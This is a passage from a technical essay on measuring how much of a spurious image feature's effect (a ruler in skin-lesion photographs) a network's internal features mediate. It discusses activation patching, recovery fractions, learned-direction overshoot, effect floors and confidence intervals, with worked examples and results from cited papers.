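Even if the new value comes from a real photograph, the combination of values can be abnormal although each value is normal. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this with an example of two neurons whose joint values always fall within a circle of radius 1. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1), both on the edge. Patching the first neuron's 1 into the second input gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from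 the centre. They show that among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the neurons' axes avoids the problem. Patching is therefore safe if the neurons vary independently, but it can produce abnormal combinations if the value of one neuron restricts the value of another.

They also built a small network to show what can go wrong. Its score is the sum of three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive, and a score above zero means class A. They took two examples of class B and shifted their activations by the average difference between the classes. Both examples switched to A, one through a unit that real A examples also use, and the other only through a unit that had output zero on every natural example of either class. Someone who looked only at the network's output would have taken both switches as evidence about how it recognises class A.

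Grant and colleagues designed this network by hand, so it shows that such errors are possible but not how common they are. They also measured three kinds of edit in real language models, and in each case the edited activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other. Their sparse autoencoder test replaced the whole layer with its reconstruction, so it supports keeping the reconstruction error in place but provides little evidence about an edit that changes one latent and keeps the error.

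Guo and colleagues report a more extreme figure, but from small groups of prompts. When they pushed activations along a latent's direction, nearly all of the push lay outside the range of variation among the prompts in the same group. Each group had at most eleven prompts, which can vary in at most ten independent directions, while the activations have thousands of dimensions, so almost any edit would look unusual.

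An unusual edit does no harm if the later layers do not respond to what is unusual about it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining the models that score a language model's answers, tries to separate harmless edits from suspect ones. It measures how far the edited activations lie from the average on ordinary inputs, scaled by how much each direction normally varies, and by default flags distances above 2. It labels a flagged edit harmful if the edit's effect is at least 10% of the original difference in output. Neither rule is reliable for a mediation test. With 100 activations, ordinary inputs themselves lie about 10 from the average on this scale, so the cut-off has to be based on their distances. Effect size can't distinguish a real mediator from a false one, because resetting a feature that does carry the ruler's effect should also have a large effect.

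A more informative check, of a kind Grant and colleagues suggest, is to look at which later units an edit switches on. With an exact pair, the experimenter can list the units that are active in the edited run but inactive on both x₀ and x₁, then test whether they are ever active on a few thousand ordinary photographs. Any that never are would be a reason to distrust the result. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, restoring the value from x₀ also tends to keep the network closer to its normal range than setting a feature to zero or to the mean, though it gives no guarantee.

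### Directions from labels and from pairs

Experimenters usually find a direction by comparing the network's activations on labelled photographs with and without the artefact. Photographs with the artefact may also show different lesions, skin or lighting, and the direction can include these differences too. Exact pairs avoid this because the two images in each pair differ only in the artefact.

In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in ResNet18, an image network. They pasted a green box into synthetic pictures of birds and a bright reflection onto skin photographs, and recorded how each addition changed the network's activations. They then measured how well different directions matched those changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the direction and the change point exactly the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

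| How they computed the direction | Green box | Reflection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in average activations, exact pairs | 0.824 | 0.617 |
| Difference in average activations, labelled images | 0.563 | 0.469 |
| Weights of a linear classifier, exact pairs | 0.101 | 0.343 |
| Weights of a linear classifier, labelled images | 0.042 | 0.328 |

The pairs gave better directions in every case, although the comparison favours them because the reference came from the same kind of pasted artefact. The method for finding the direction mattered even more. A linear classifier is trained to tell the two groups apart, and may give a large weight to a neuron that the artefact does not affect, to cancel noise in another neuron.

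Even the best direction for the reflection misses much of the change within a pair. If a direction has a cosine similarity of 0.617 with the change in one pair, resetting it leaves about 79% of the length of that change in place. A small mediated effect might then mean only that the direction was a poor match. Computing the direction from the same pair being tested causes the opposite problem. Resetting it turns h₁ into h₀ exactly, so the direction seems to carry everything that passes through the layer. Experimenters should therefore compute the direction from one set of pairs and test it on another.

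A poor direction can also damage the classification of images that never had the artefact. Photographs with an artefact may contain more lesions of one kind, and a direction fitted to labels can then pick up signs of that lesion. Suppressing the direction removes those signs from clean photographs too. But Bareeva and colleagues found severe damage even with the green-box direction from exact pairs. In this experiment the box was a backdoor trigger that made the network answer class 1. To suppress it, they set the direction to its average over images without the box:

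h′ = h − (v·h − average of v·h over clean images) v

Accuracy on pictures with the box rose from 12.1% to 100%, but accuracy on clean pictures fell from 98.8% to 40.1%. Clean birds of class 1 also had high values along the direction, and setting every picture's value to the same average pushed them towards class 0. A network that answered class 0 for every picture would get the same scores, because all the pictures with the box belong to class 0, so the 100% alone does not show that the problem was fixed.

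The damage came from a replacement value that ignored how clean pictures differ from one another. The labels did not cause it, because the direction came from pairs. Restoring each picture's own original value would have avoided the damage, because a clean picture already has that value and would not change. When Bareeva and colleagues applied the correction only to pictures in which a detector had found the box, accuracy on clean pictures recovered to 97.6%. Accuracy on pictures with the box was 97.0%, even though their replacement value was still an average.

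## The recovery fraction and how to read it

The recovery fraction compares the outputs of the three runs on one photograph: y_marked with the ruler, y_original without it, and y_suppressed with the ruler in place but the feature reset.

R = (y_marked − y_suppressed) / (y_marked − y_original)

The recovery fraction R is the mediated effect M divided by the total effect T. Let y be the malignant logit minus the benign one. Suppose the ruler raises y from 0.4 to 2.4, and resetting the feature lowers it to 0.9. Then M is 1.5, T is 2.0 and R is 0.75, so resetting the feature removes three quarters of the ruler's effect. The remaining 0.5 is the direct effect D, and in general R = 1 − D/T.

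### The same fraction in other fields

Statisticians call M/T the proportion mediated. The statistics package paper *manymome* gives the formula for a simple linear model. If the treatment changes the mediator by a, each unit of the mediator changes the outcome by b, and the treatment adds c to the outcome by other routes, the proportion is ab/(ab + c). The ruler latent in the previous section rose by 7 and each unit added 0.2 to the logit, so ab is 1.4. If the ruler added another 0.6 by other routes, the proportion would be 0.7. The formula assumes that b is the same with and without the ruler, but R doesn't require this assumption because all three outputs come from actual runs.

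More than a third of the studies in a scoping review, *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, reported this proportion. The review warns that it is unstable with fewer than 500 participants. For a single exact pair, R has no sampling error, but it is still unreliable when T is very small, because T is the divisor.

Some studies hold the mediator at one fixed value for everyone and subtract the resulting direct effect from the total effect. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that the remainder loses its causal meaning if treatment and mediator interact, because the direct effect then depends on the chosen value. R uses each photograph's original value, so M and D still add up to T.

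Researchers who study language models use a similar score in causal tracing, which copies activations from a clean run into a corrupted one. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) defines this restoration score as the change that the patch produces, divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. If the original photograph is the clean input, the score equals R. If the photograph with the ruler is the clean input, the score equals the insertion effect divided by T. One network in the previous section had a removal effect of 2.0, an insertion effect of 0.5 and a total effect of 3.0, so its scores are 0.67 and 0.17, respectively.

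Causal tracing originally corrupted the input by adding random noise. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a similar word, which is closer to an exact pair. In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was two to five times higher with noise. They recommend swapping words because noise produces inputs unlike any the network saw in training.

Papers also divide by different quantities. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, divide by the starting logit difference, which is 2.4 in the ruler example. On their scale the feature scores 63%, complete removal of the ruler's effect scores 83%, and 100% means the two classes are tied. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) divides by the absolute size of the gap. The paper searches for connections that maximise the score, and without the absolute value, making wrong answers more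 wrong would raise the score. With this formula, full recovery in the ruler example, where the logit difference falls from 2.4 to 0.4, scores −1.

### Logits and probabilities

With two classes, the probability of "malignant" is 1/(1 + e^(−y)). The three outputs in the example become 0.917 with the ruler, 0.599 on the original and 0.711 with the feature reset. R is then 0.206/0.318, or about 0.65, instead of the 0.75 computed from logit differences. The size of this gap depends on how malignant the rest of the photograph looks. The table shows what happens when all three logit differences move up or down by 3 and the effects of the ruler and the feature on them stay the same.

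| Original | With ruler | Feature reset | R in logits | R in probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2.6 | −0.6 | −2.1 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 3.4 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

In the last row, the network assigns its answer a probability close to 1, so the final half unit of the fall contributes nearly as much as the 1.5 units before it.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences because a language model builds its output by adding up contributions from its parts. Adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. Probabilities can also hide parts that work against the answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. Their cut-off for detecting a harmful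 part was a fall of 0.027. Patching an attention head already known to hurt performance lowered the probability by 0.022, so the head went undetected, although the logit difference revealed it.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) notes that probabilities allow comparisons between models whose logits have different scales, and show how an answer ranks against the rest of the vocabulary. *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds probability differences for tasks where raw logits can mislead, for example because neighbouring words absorb much of the probability. These reasons for reporting probabilities carry less weight for R in a two-class classifier, because multiplying every logit by the same number leaves R unchanged and no third answer can absorb probability. Logits are therefore the better scale for R, but the raw probabilities are still worth reporting because they show whether the choice of scale makes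 a practical difference.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that merely damages the network tends to make its answers more even, which pulls the logit difference towards zero. In the ruler example, such damage could lower the difference from 2.4 to 0.9, just as recovery would. Looking at the two logits separately can expose this. Using a photograph from the table's top row is also safer, because damage would pull the difference up from −0.6 towards zero, away from the original value of −2.6, making R negative.

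With more than two classes, the experimenter also has to choose which logits to compare. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses ten confidence classes and subtracts the average logit of the other nine from the logit of the original class. Another comparison could give a different R, so the experimenter should choose one before seeing the results.

### Zero, one and values outside that range

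If R is 0, resetting the feature left the output at 2.4. The ruler may not change the feature, later layers may ignore it, or another feature may produce the same effect on its own. If R is 1, the output went back to 0.4. Other routes may still be active but cancel out, because D is a net effect. For example, one route could raise the logit difference by 0.6 while another lowers it by 0.6.

A negative R means that the feature was reducing the ruler's effect. For example, if resetting the feature raised the output from 2.4 to 2.8, R would be −0.2. An R above 1 means that the reset lowered the output below its original value of 0.4. At an output of 0.0, R is 1.2 and D is −0.4, so with the feature reset, the ruler shifts the output toward benign.

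Proportions below 0 or above 1 also occur in statistics. *The double-edged sword effect of AI technological disruption awareness* reports two psychological routes that account for 26.8% and −25.5% of the same total effect. Each is clearly different from zero, but together they account for only about 1%. *Intrinsic functional connectivity brain networks mediate effect of age on sociability* reports a proportion of 1.19 for one brain network, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 4.28, so the study does not establish that the true value is above 1.

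According to the scoping review, proportions below zero or above one are meaningless, and the *manymome* software computes the proportion only if all the effects have the same sign. Such values are meaningless as shares, since nothing can carry 120% of an effect. For a classifier, though, the value still describes what happened, because the output did fall to 0.0. Reporting the three outputs with R prevents readers from mistaking it for a share.

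Model components with opposing effects can also make an incomplete explanation look complete. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that consistently lower performance. A researcher who finds half the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones may recover all of the original performance, or even more.

### Adding up several features

Suppose we measure R for two features separately, then reset both together in another run. The table shows four ways the results can combine.

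| How the features are connected | R for A | R for B | R for both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate contributions | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| A acts only through B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Contributions can be added only when they are separate. In the other rows the sum is 1.5, 0 or 2, and working out the last column from the first two requires knowing how the features are connected.

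Zhang and Nanda found a large discrepancy of this kind in GPT-2 XL. They restored groups of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring layers and compared each joint effect with the sum of the effects from restoring the same layers individually. The peak joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak sum. They measured these effects in probabilities, which distort sums, but joint restoration typically gave at least 20% more across their other settings, some of which used logits. They suggest that several layers may jointly do something that none does alone, or that restoring them together stops corrupted information from passing between them. Testing a claim about a group of features therefore requires a run that intervenes on the whole group at once.

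### Resetting every route at once

A layer that all information has to pass through always carries the entire total effect. To see why, let h be any set of activations through which all of the input's influence on the output must pass. The output is then some function F(h, s), where s stands for everything else the later layers use, such as their weights, and is the same in both runs. With h₁ from the photograph with the ruler and h₀ from the original:

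y_marked = F(h₁, s)

y_original = F(h₀, s)

Resetting the whole set replaces h₁ with h₀, so y_suppressed = F(h₀, s) = y_original. R is therefore exactly 1 for every photograph, however nonlinear F is.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, call such a set a complete cut. In a language model, all positions of one layer form a complete cut if each layer takes input only from the one before and the two texts have the same length, alignment and padding. The last layer's state at the final position, which Tanyel and Ayvaz call the readout, is also a complete cut, because the model computes its next word from that state alone. In an image network, if a connection skips the layer, the set also has to include whatever that connection carries.

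The whole-layer code check in the previous section relies on this identity. If resetting a supposedly complete layer gives R = 0.93, and rounding errors are much smaller than the 0.07 shortfall, something is wrong. The code may have missed a skip connection or some positions, or left dropout on. Testing layers from last to first narrows the search, because the fault usually lies near the first layer tested where R is not 1. With a sparse autoencoder, resetting every latent and the reconstruction error must also give R = 1. If the experimenter resets only the latents, the shortfall shows how much of the ruler's effect depends on the reconstruction error.

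A set that leaves some routes open has no such guarantee, and its R can exceed 1. In Pythia-410m, Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced the states at the adjective and the verb of a film review with those from a review of the opposite sentiment. This produced 120.3% of the total effect at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15, although the method copied real states and involved no training.

### Learned directions that exceed the whole state

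At a complete cut, resetting the entire state gives exactly T, but resetting a single direction within that state can give well above T. This often happens with directions found by distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that copying its value from a run on one input into a run on another makes the model give the first input's answer. Researchers have often taken a larger effect as better evidence that the direction represents the concept.

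Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether the excess comes from the network or from the training. For each combination of 90 tasks and 14 language models (124 million to 32 billion parameters), they trained one direction at the readout. They trained it with several objectives from the same random starting points, then measured its effect on separate test pairs. They kept 1,168 combinations after excluding those with too little data or no clear total effect.

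With cross-entropy, the usual objective, the effect exceeded the total effect, T, in 1,103 cases. Each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T. Cross-entropy loss falls as the probability of the desired answer rises, so a larger effect keeps lowering the loss until the model is nearly certain. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match each pair's total effect, the effect differed from T by a median of 3.0%.

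A small example shows how a part can exceed the whole. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, and resetting it to its original value changes them by Δ = (1, 0). Suppose also that the malignancy score falls by the sum of the two changes, so its slope is w = (1, 1). Resetting the whole state lowers the score by 1. Resetting only a direction d, of length one, lowers it by

(w·d)(d·Δ)

The largest result comes from the direction halfway between Δ and w, about (0.92, 0.38). Resetting it changes the state by (0.85, 0.35) and lowers the score by 1.21. The rest of the reset, (0.15, −0.35), raises the score by 0.21. The ruler never changed the second number, but resetting the direction moves it by 0.35, and the rest of the reset moves it back. Similarly, resetting the direction in the previous section changed a neuron to −0.44, although it had been 1 in both photographs.

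An R above 1 for a learned direction is therefore weak evidence that the network contains a mechanism opposing the ruler. When the change in the output is close to linear, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can exceed the whole only if the others are negative in total. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that if all pairs share one readout direction, the largest possible effect, as a multiple of T, is

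½(1 + 1/cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the average change in the state and the readout direction. The example has θ = 45°, which gives 1.21. In their two-answer tasks the median angle was 79.7°, which gives about 3.3. In 13 of the models, the prediction from this angle differed from the largest effect they could find by a median of 2.1% to 5.6%.

They also checked whether imperfect pairs could explain the excess. Some grammar tasks changed the noun as well as its number, such as "minister" to "senators". When they rebuilt the pairs so that only the number changed, the median for each model was between 1.20 and 2.14 times T, almost the same as before. Using new names did not remove the excess either.

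Most locations inside the network are not complete cuts, so Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the effect of each direction with the effect of replacing the whole state at the same location. In six smaller models, directions trained by DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than replacing the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At some of these locations, replacing the whole state had no significant positive effect. This pattern can occur when changing the direction activates routes that are normally dormant. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole state at the same location.

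These results change how to read some published scores. On the CausalGym benchmark, DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as replacing the whole state, which Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute to DAS's objective. Another study reported a sentiment direction that recovered 109.8% of the effect at a complete cut. Tanyel and Ayvaz's rerun gave 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the direction may not recover more of the effect than the whole state does.

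All of the models were language models, and an image classifier might have a different range of possible effects. But the geometry doesn't depend on the kind of input, so a ruler direction trained to lower the malignancy score could have the same problem. A sparse autoencoder is trained without the score, so its training doesn't favor latents that lower it, but picking the latent with the highest R out of thousands may reintroduce some of that bias. As a remedy, Tanyel and Ayvaz propose replacing the whole state at the same location and reporting that effect next to the feature's, which takes little extra computation. This also works for sparse autoencoder latents, whose separate effects need not add up to the effect of replacing the whole state.

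### Counting changed answers

A simpler score counts how often resetting the feature changes the predicted class. The three photographs below all have T = 2.0 and R = 0.75. The network classifies a photograph as "malignant" whenever the logit difference is above zero.

| Original | With ruler | Feature reset | What happens to the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.9 | Malignant throughout |
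| −0.2 | 1.8 | 0.3 | The ruler changes it, and the reset does not change it back |
| −1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | The ruler changes it, and the reset changes it back |

Makelov and colleagues measured both kinds of score in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model had to name the person who receives something. They patched in activations from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order. Their fraction is the drop in the logit difference between the names, divided by the starting difference, so 100% means the two names have equal logits.

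| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned direction inside layer 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Whole state after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in that state | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The direction inside layer 8 removed almost half of the model's preference for the right name but rarely changed its answer. Makelov and colleagues argue that an effect of this size matters because three such parts together would change the answer reliably. Counting changed answers can also overstate one part's contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if many parts contribute, the one that happens to push the output over the threshold can look responsible for everything.

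Counting desired answers can also hide cases where a learned direction has a larger effect than the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz found 317 task and model combinations in which both gave the desired answer on every test pair, although the direction changed the logits more.

A count of changed answers is still useful when the decision itself matters, as it does to a patient. The denominator should then be the number of answers the ruler changes. If the ruler turns 40 of 200 answers from benign to malignant, and resetting the feature turns 10 of them back, the feature accounts for a quarter of the changed answers. Reporting the 10 as 5% of all photographs would give a figure that also depends on how often the ruler changes an answer.

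## Inputs on which the pattern has almost no effect

The ruler has almost no effect on some photographs. Suppose the logit difference is 1.10 with the ruler, 1.08 on the original, and 1.00 with the ruler in place but the feature reset. The mediated effect M is 0.10 and the total effect T is 0.02, so the recovery fraction R is 5. All three runs are sound; the feature raised the logit difference by 0.10 and other routes lowered it by 0.08, which left 0.02. But a recovery of 500% makes a trivial effect of 0.10 look like the strongest result in the experiment.

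A single photograph with T near zero can also distort the mean of R. If a second photograph has M = 1.5 and T = 2.0, its R is 0.75, and the mean of the two ratios is about 2.9. Dividing the mean of M by the mean of T instead gives 0.80/1.01, or about 0.79.

A ratio with a tiny divisor is also unstable. If the original had given 1.12 instead of 1.08, T would be −0.02 and R would be −5. Many networks run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that represents values between 1 and 2 in steps of 1/128. Rounding the three outputs to the nearest step changes R from 5 to 4.33.

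Large ratios are more likely if the feature is set to zero rather than to its value on the original, because this also removes what the feature contributes even without the ruler. If that contribution is 0.4, removing it adds 0.4 / 0.02 = 20 to R on a photograph with T = 0.02.

Researchers have several ways of dealing with small divisors. The table applies them to the two photographs above.

| Guard | T = 0.02 | T = 2.0 | Summary |
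| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 | 0.75 | Mean 2.88 |
| Effect floor of 0.05 | Left out | 0.75 | Mean 0.75 |
| Constant of 0.1 added to the divisor | 0.83 | 0.71 | Mean 0.77 |
| Clipping to between 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.75 | Mean 0.88 |
| Ratio of means | Not computed | Not computed | 0.79 |
| Is the reset output closer to the original? | Yes | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| No division | M = 0.10 | M = 1.5 | Mean M 0.80, mean T 1.01 |

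### Setting an effect floor

The experimenter sets an effect floor τ and computes R only on photographs where |T| ≥ τ. The floor has to apply to the absolute value, because a floor on T itself would also drop photographs on which the ruler strongly lowers the score.

In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) used a floor when studying how the language model Llama-3.3-70B represents the expertise of the person it is talking to. The model had played both speakers in dialogues about planning a research project, with personas from high-school student to professor. For pairs of dialogues that differed in one speaker's expertise, they added the difference in activations to one dialogue at a chosen layer and measured how much this changed the confidence of a probe at the last layer. Their score is this change divided by the gap between the probe's confidence on the two unaltered dialogues.

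They excluded the 20.1% of cells where the gap was below 0.05, because the probe could not distinguish the two conditions there. In the remaining cells, the score was 0.01 when they patched at layer 8 and above 0.90 from layer 40 onwards. Excluding these cells does not distort the comparison between layers, because the gap depends on the dialogues and the turn, not on the patched layer. But it limits the claim to cases where the last layer distinguishes the two levels of expertise.

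The conclusion of the ruler test narrows in the same way, from "the feature carries 75% of the ruler's effect" to "among photographs where the ruler noticeably changes the classifier's output, the feature carries 75% of the ruler's effect". The narrower claim may well be more useful, but readers need to know how many photographs were excluded and whether they have something in common, such as unusually large lesions.

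A floor that the experimenter chooses after seeing the results can manufacture a finding. Consider six photographs on which the feature matters only when the ruler's effect is large:

| T | M | R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | −0.04 | −0.20 |

A floor of 0.1 keeps all six inputs and gives a mean R of 0.27. Raising the floor to 0.5 increases the mean to 0.45, and raising it to 1.0 increases it to 0.75. Each floor sounds reasonable by itself, so an experimenter who tries all three can choose the one that supports the conclusion they prefer.

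The experimenter can set the floor τ in advance by measuring T on the control network, which never saw rulers in training, and choosing the size that only 5% of photographs exceed. This calculation doesn't use recovery values, so the floor can't favour a particular feature. If the ruler covers part of the lesion, though, the control network may respond strongly for that reason, and the floor will be too high. Repeating the analysis at half and at twice the chosen floor shows whether the conclusion depends on that choice.

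In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) set a minimum for the average total effect instead of for the effect on each input. They trained three language models on synthetic medical notes containing names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses, then looked for autoencoder latents that carry this personal data. They define the total effect as the rise in the log-probability of the original item when the text contains that item instead of a different one. Requiring an average of at least 0.05 over 50 pairs kept 10 of the 12 combinations of model and data type, and with them 150 of the 180 candidate latents.

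They counted 146 of the 150 (97.3%) as indistinguishable from a random direction. Doubling the floor would remove two more combinations and leave 116 of 120 (96.7%), so this result hardly depends on the floor. But requiring an average to exceed a floor does not establish that an effect exists. The average for phone numbers in one model was 0.067, just above the floor, and such an average can come from 50 small effects or from large ones that nearly cancel.

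### Adding a constant, or clipping

A constant in the divisor keeps every photograph in the analysis:

R_ε = sign(T) · M / (|T| + ε)

The sign and the absolute value guard against a zero divisor. If the experimenter simply added ε = 0.1 to T, the divisor would be zero for a photograph with T = −0.1.

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) use this form for a related ratio. They study image generators that have been edited to stop producing a concept, such as cats. For each latent, they divide its average response to the concept after the edit by its average response before, add a small constant to the divisor, and clip the result to between 0 and 1. Their ratio compares internal responses instead of outputs, but it has the same problem when a latent barely responded to the concept before the edit.

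The formula equals R multiplied by |T|/(|T| + ε), so it shrinks every ratio, most of all when the effect is small. With ε = 0.1, a feature that carries all of an effect of 0.1 scores 0.5, and one that carries all of an effect of 2.0 scores 0.95. Comparing two features on the same photograph is still fair, because the formula shrinks both scores by the same factor, but comparing two groups of photographs is not. If the ruler has a smaller effect on benign lesions than on malignant ones, its influence will appear less mediated on the benign ones even if the true fraction is the same.

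Clipping replaces every R below 0 with 0 and every R above 1 with 1. This limits how much one photograph can change the mean, but it turns the meaningless 5 in the example into a perfect score of 1. It can also create a result from noise. If T is 0.02 for a set of photographs and resetting an irrelevant feature moves the output up or down by 0.02 at random, half the ratios are 1 and half are −1, so their mean is 0 before clipping and 0.5 after.

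*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) clips recovery ratios because its main statistical guarantees require bounded scores. Asiaee argues that clipping is often acceptable because extreme values can come from interventions that push a network outside its normal range. The paper's reporting checklist does not include the share of ratios that were clipped, although that share affects how to read the average. For example, if ratios are capped at 1, two pairs with ratios of 0.94 and 1.50 have a mean of 0.97, the same as two pairs that both have a ratio of 0.97.

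In *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained 75 networks that compress a record, such as a row of bank data, into a short code and then reconstruct it. They changed a group of columns and measured how far the code moved, then measured it again with one layer frozen at its values for the unchanged record. None of the ratios between these measurements fell outside 0 to 1, which Roy and colleagues take partly as evidence that the networks behave almost linearly.

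Their other explanation is correct. Each layer in these networks is a complete cut, so freezing it gives a ratio of 1 whether or not the network is linear. The ratios were near 1 for every layer, so they can't be used to distinguish the layers. They also measure effects as distances, which are never negative, so the remaining effect can't be below zero and the ratio can't exceed 1. A count of out-of-range values is useful only when such values are possible, which requires keeping the sign of each effect.

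### The mean of the ratios and the ratio of the means

Dividing the mean of M by the mean of T gives the same result as dividing their sums, which is a weighted average of the individual fractions:

ΣM / ΣT = Σ(T · R) / ΣT

The ratio of means weights each photograph's ratio by its total effect. In the opening example, the photograph with R = 5 has a weight of 1% and the other has 99%. The mean of the ratios weights them equally, so it measures the fraction the feature carries on a typical photograph, while the ratio of means measures the fraction it carries of all the movement that the ruler causes. For the six photographs in the table, the mean of the ratios is 0.27 and the ratio of means is 0.52. Neither is wrong, but the ratio of means is far less sensitive to photographs on which the ruler has almost no effect.

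In a ratio of means, however, effects with opposite signs cancel. Suppose the ruler raises the logit difference by 2.0 on one photograph and lowers it by 1.9 on another, and M is 1.5 and −0.3 respectively. The fractions are 0.75 and 0.16, but the ratio of means is 0.6/0.05 = 12. Lee and colleagues measured average total effects for names of 0.609, −0.283 and −0.604 in their three models. Pooling the models would give an average of −0.093, which is closer to zero than any of the three effects.

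One remedy is to give M the sign of T and divide by the absolute effects:

Σ(sign(T) · M) / Σ|T|

In the example this is 1.8/3.9, or 0.46. But absolute values never cancel, so the noise in T adds up in the divisor over a large set of photographs on which the pattern has no real effect. It is often better to split the photographs by something known in advance, such as the diagnosis, and report a ratio for each group.

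Lee and colleagues calculate their mediation fraction as a ratio of means. For names in Gemma-2-9B, setting a candidate latent to zero reduced the average effect from 0.609 to 0.408, a mediation fraction of about 33%. For email addresses, the average effect fell only from 2.580 to 2.504, or 3%. However, they set the latent to zero at the token just before the personal item, where the two texts are still identical, so its mediated effect at that position is exactly zero. Their fraction instead measures how much the latent helps the model predict the item in general.

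The 97.3% figure comes from another ratio, which divides the effect remaining after suppressing a latent by the effect remaining after a random change of the same size. A latent counts as indistinguishable from random if this ratio is between 0.5 and 2. For email addresses in Llama-3.1-8B, the random change left 3.559 of an effect of 3.560. Suppressing a latent that carried 40% of the effect would leave 60%, so the ratio would be about 0.6 and the latent would count as indistinguishable from random. The result is good evidence that few of the candidates carried most of an effect, but it can't rule out moderate contributions. Comparing the amounts removed instead of the amounts remaining would have been more sensitive.

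### Ranks and undivided effects

Another approach is to stop reporting effects as fractions. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, studied models that score how likely two passages are to have the same author. Each test case had an anchor passage, a second passage by the same authors and a third by different authors. They copied activations from the second passage into the run on the third and measured what percentage of the gap between the two passages' scores this closed. For one model, the scores were so close that tiny changes produced enormous percentages.

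Their main figures therefore use rank recovery, the share of cases in which the same-author passage still scores higher after patching. It always lies between 0 and 1, and no single case can dominate it. But it counts a gap of 0.001 the same as a gap of 1, so cases with almost no effect add random results instead of outliers.

It also includes only cases that the model ranked correctly before patching. In the hardest group, where the two sets of authors overlap, this excluded 34% to 44% of the cases, depending on the model. The models are therefore compared on different cases. Restricting the comparison to cases that all of them ranked correctly would avoid this. The formula also needs a baseline. If the same-author passage keeps its unpatched score, a patch that does nothing scores a perfect 1, and one that makes the two scores equal counts as a failure.

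For the ruler test, we can avoid this difficulty with a simpler measure, the number of photographs whose reset output is closer to the original output than to the output with the ruler. These are the photographs with R above one half, but counting them this way requires no division. The count includes R = 5 as a success, so it can't detect overshooting.

Reporting M and T without dividing them loses no information. Kulumba and colleagues include an undivided measure, the average absolute change in the score after patching each layer. Taking the absolute value removes the direction of the change and makes the average positive even when the changes are pure noise. Keeping the sign avoids both problems. A plot with T on the horizontal axis and M on the vertical works well, because a photograph's R is the slope of the line from the origin to its point. Photographs on which the ruler has almost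 no effect lie near the origin if M is also small. If M is large, they lie far above or below it, which identifies them as cases of opposing routes.

Different networks produce logits on different scales, and some researchers divide only to get a convenient scale. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, patch a language model that is comparing two numbers, and note that the divisor in their recovery score gives only a rough scale for the logit difference. For that purpose, dividing every M by the same number, such as the average |T|, works just as well and prevents a single small divisor from producing an outlier.

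The undivided effects are worth reporting alongside any ratio. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues divided the effect of a selected latent by the effect of a random direction of the same size. Their best latent had a ratio of about 1,995 because the random direction changed the log-probability by only about 0.001. Across nine prompt formats, the latent's effect varied by a factor of about two, but the ratio ranged from 423 to 3,791. The undivided effects already show that the latent was unusual, since it lowered the log-probability by 1.06 and none of 20 other directions from the same autoencoder came close. Elsewhere, a latent with an effect of 0.014 had a ratio of 115, but they rightly classed it as noise because they also required a minimum effect.

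### Intervals for a ratio

R has no sampling error for one exact pair, but an average over a sample of photographs needs a confidence interval. The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, works poorly for a ratio whose denominator might be close to zero.

The statistician E. C. Fieller found a way around the division. If the true ratio of means is θ, then M − θT averages zero over the population. For each possible θ, the experimenter can test whether the sample average of M − θT is compatible with zero, and the interval consists of every θ that passes. With m and t for the sample means, v_m and v_t for the squares of their standard errors, v_mt for their covariance, and c = 1.96 for 95% confidence, a value passes if

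(m − θt)² ≤ c² (v_m − 2θ·v_mt + θ²·v_t)

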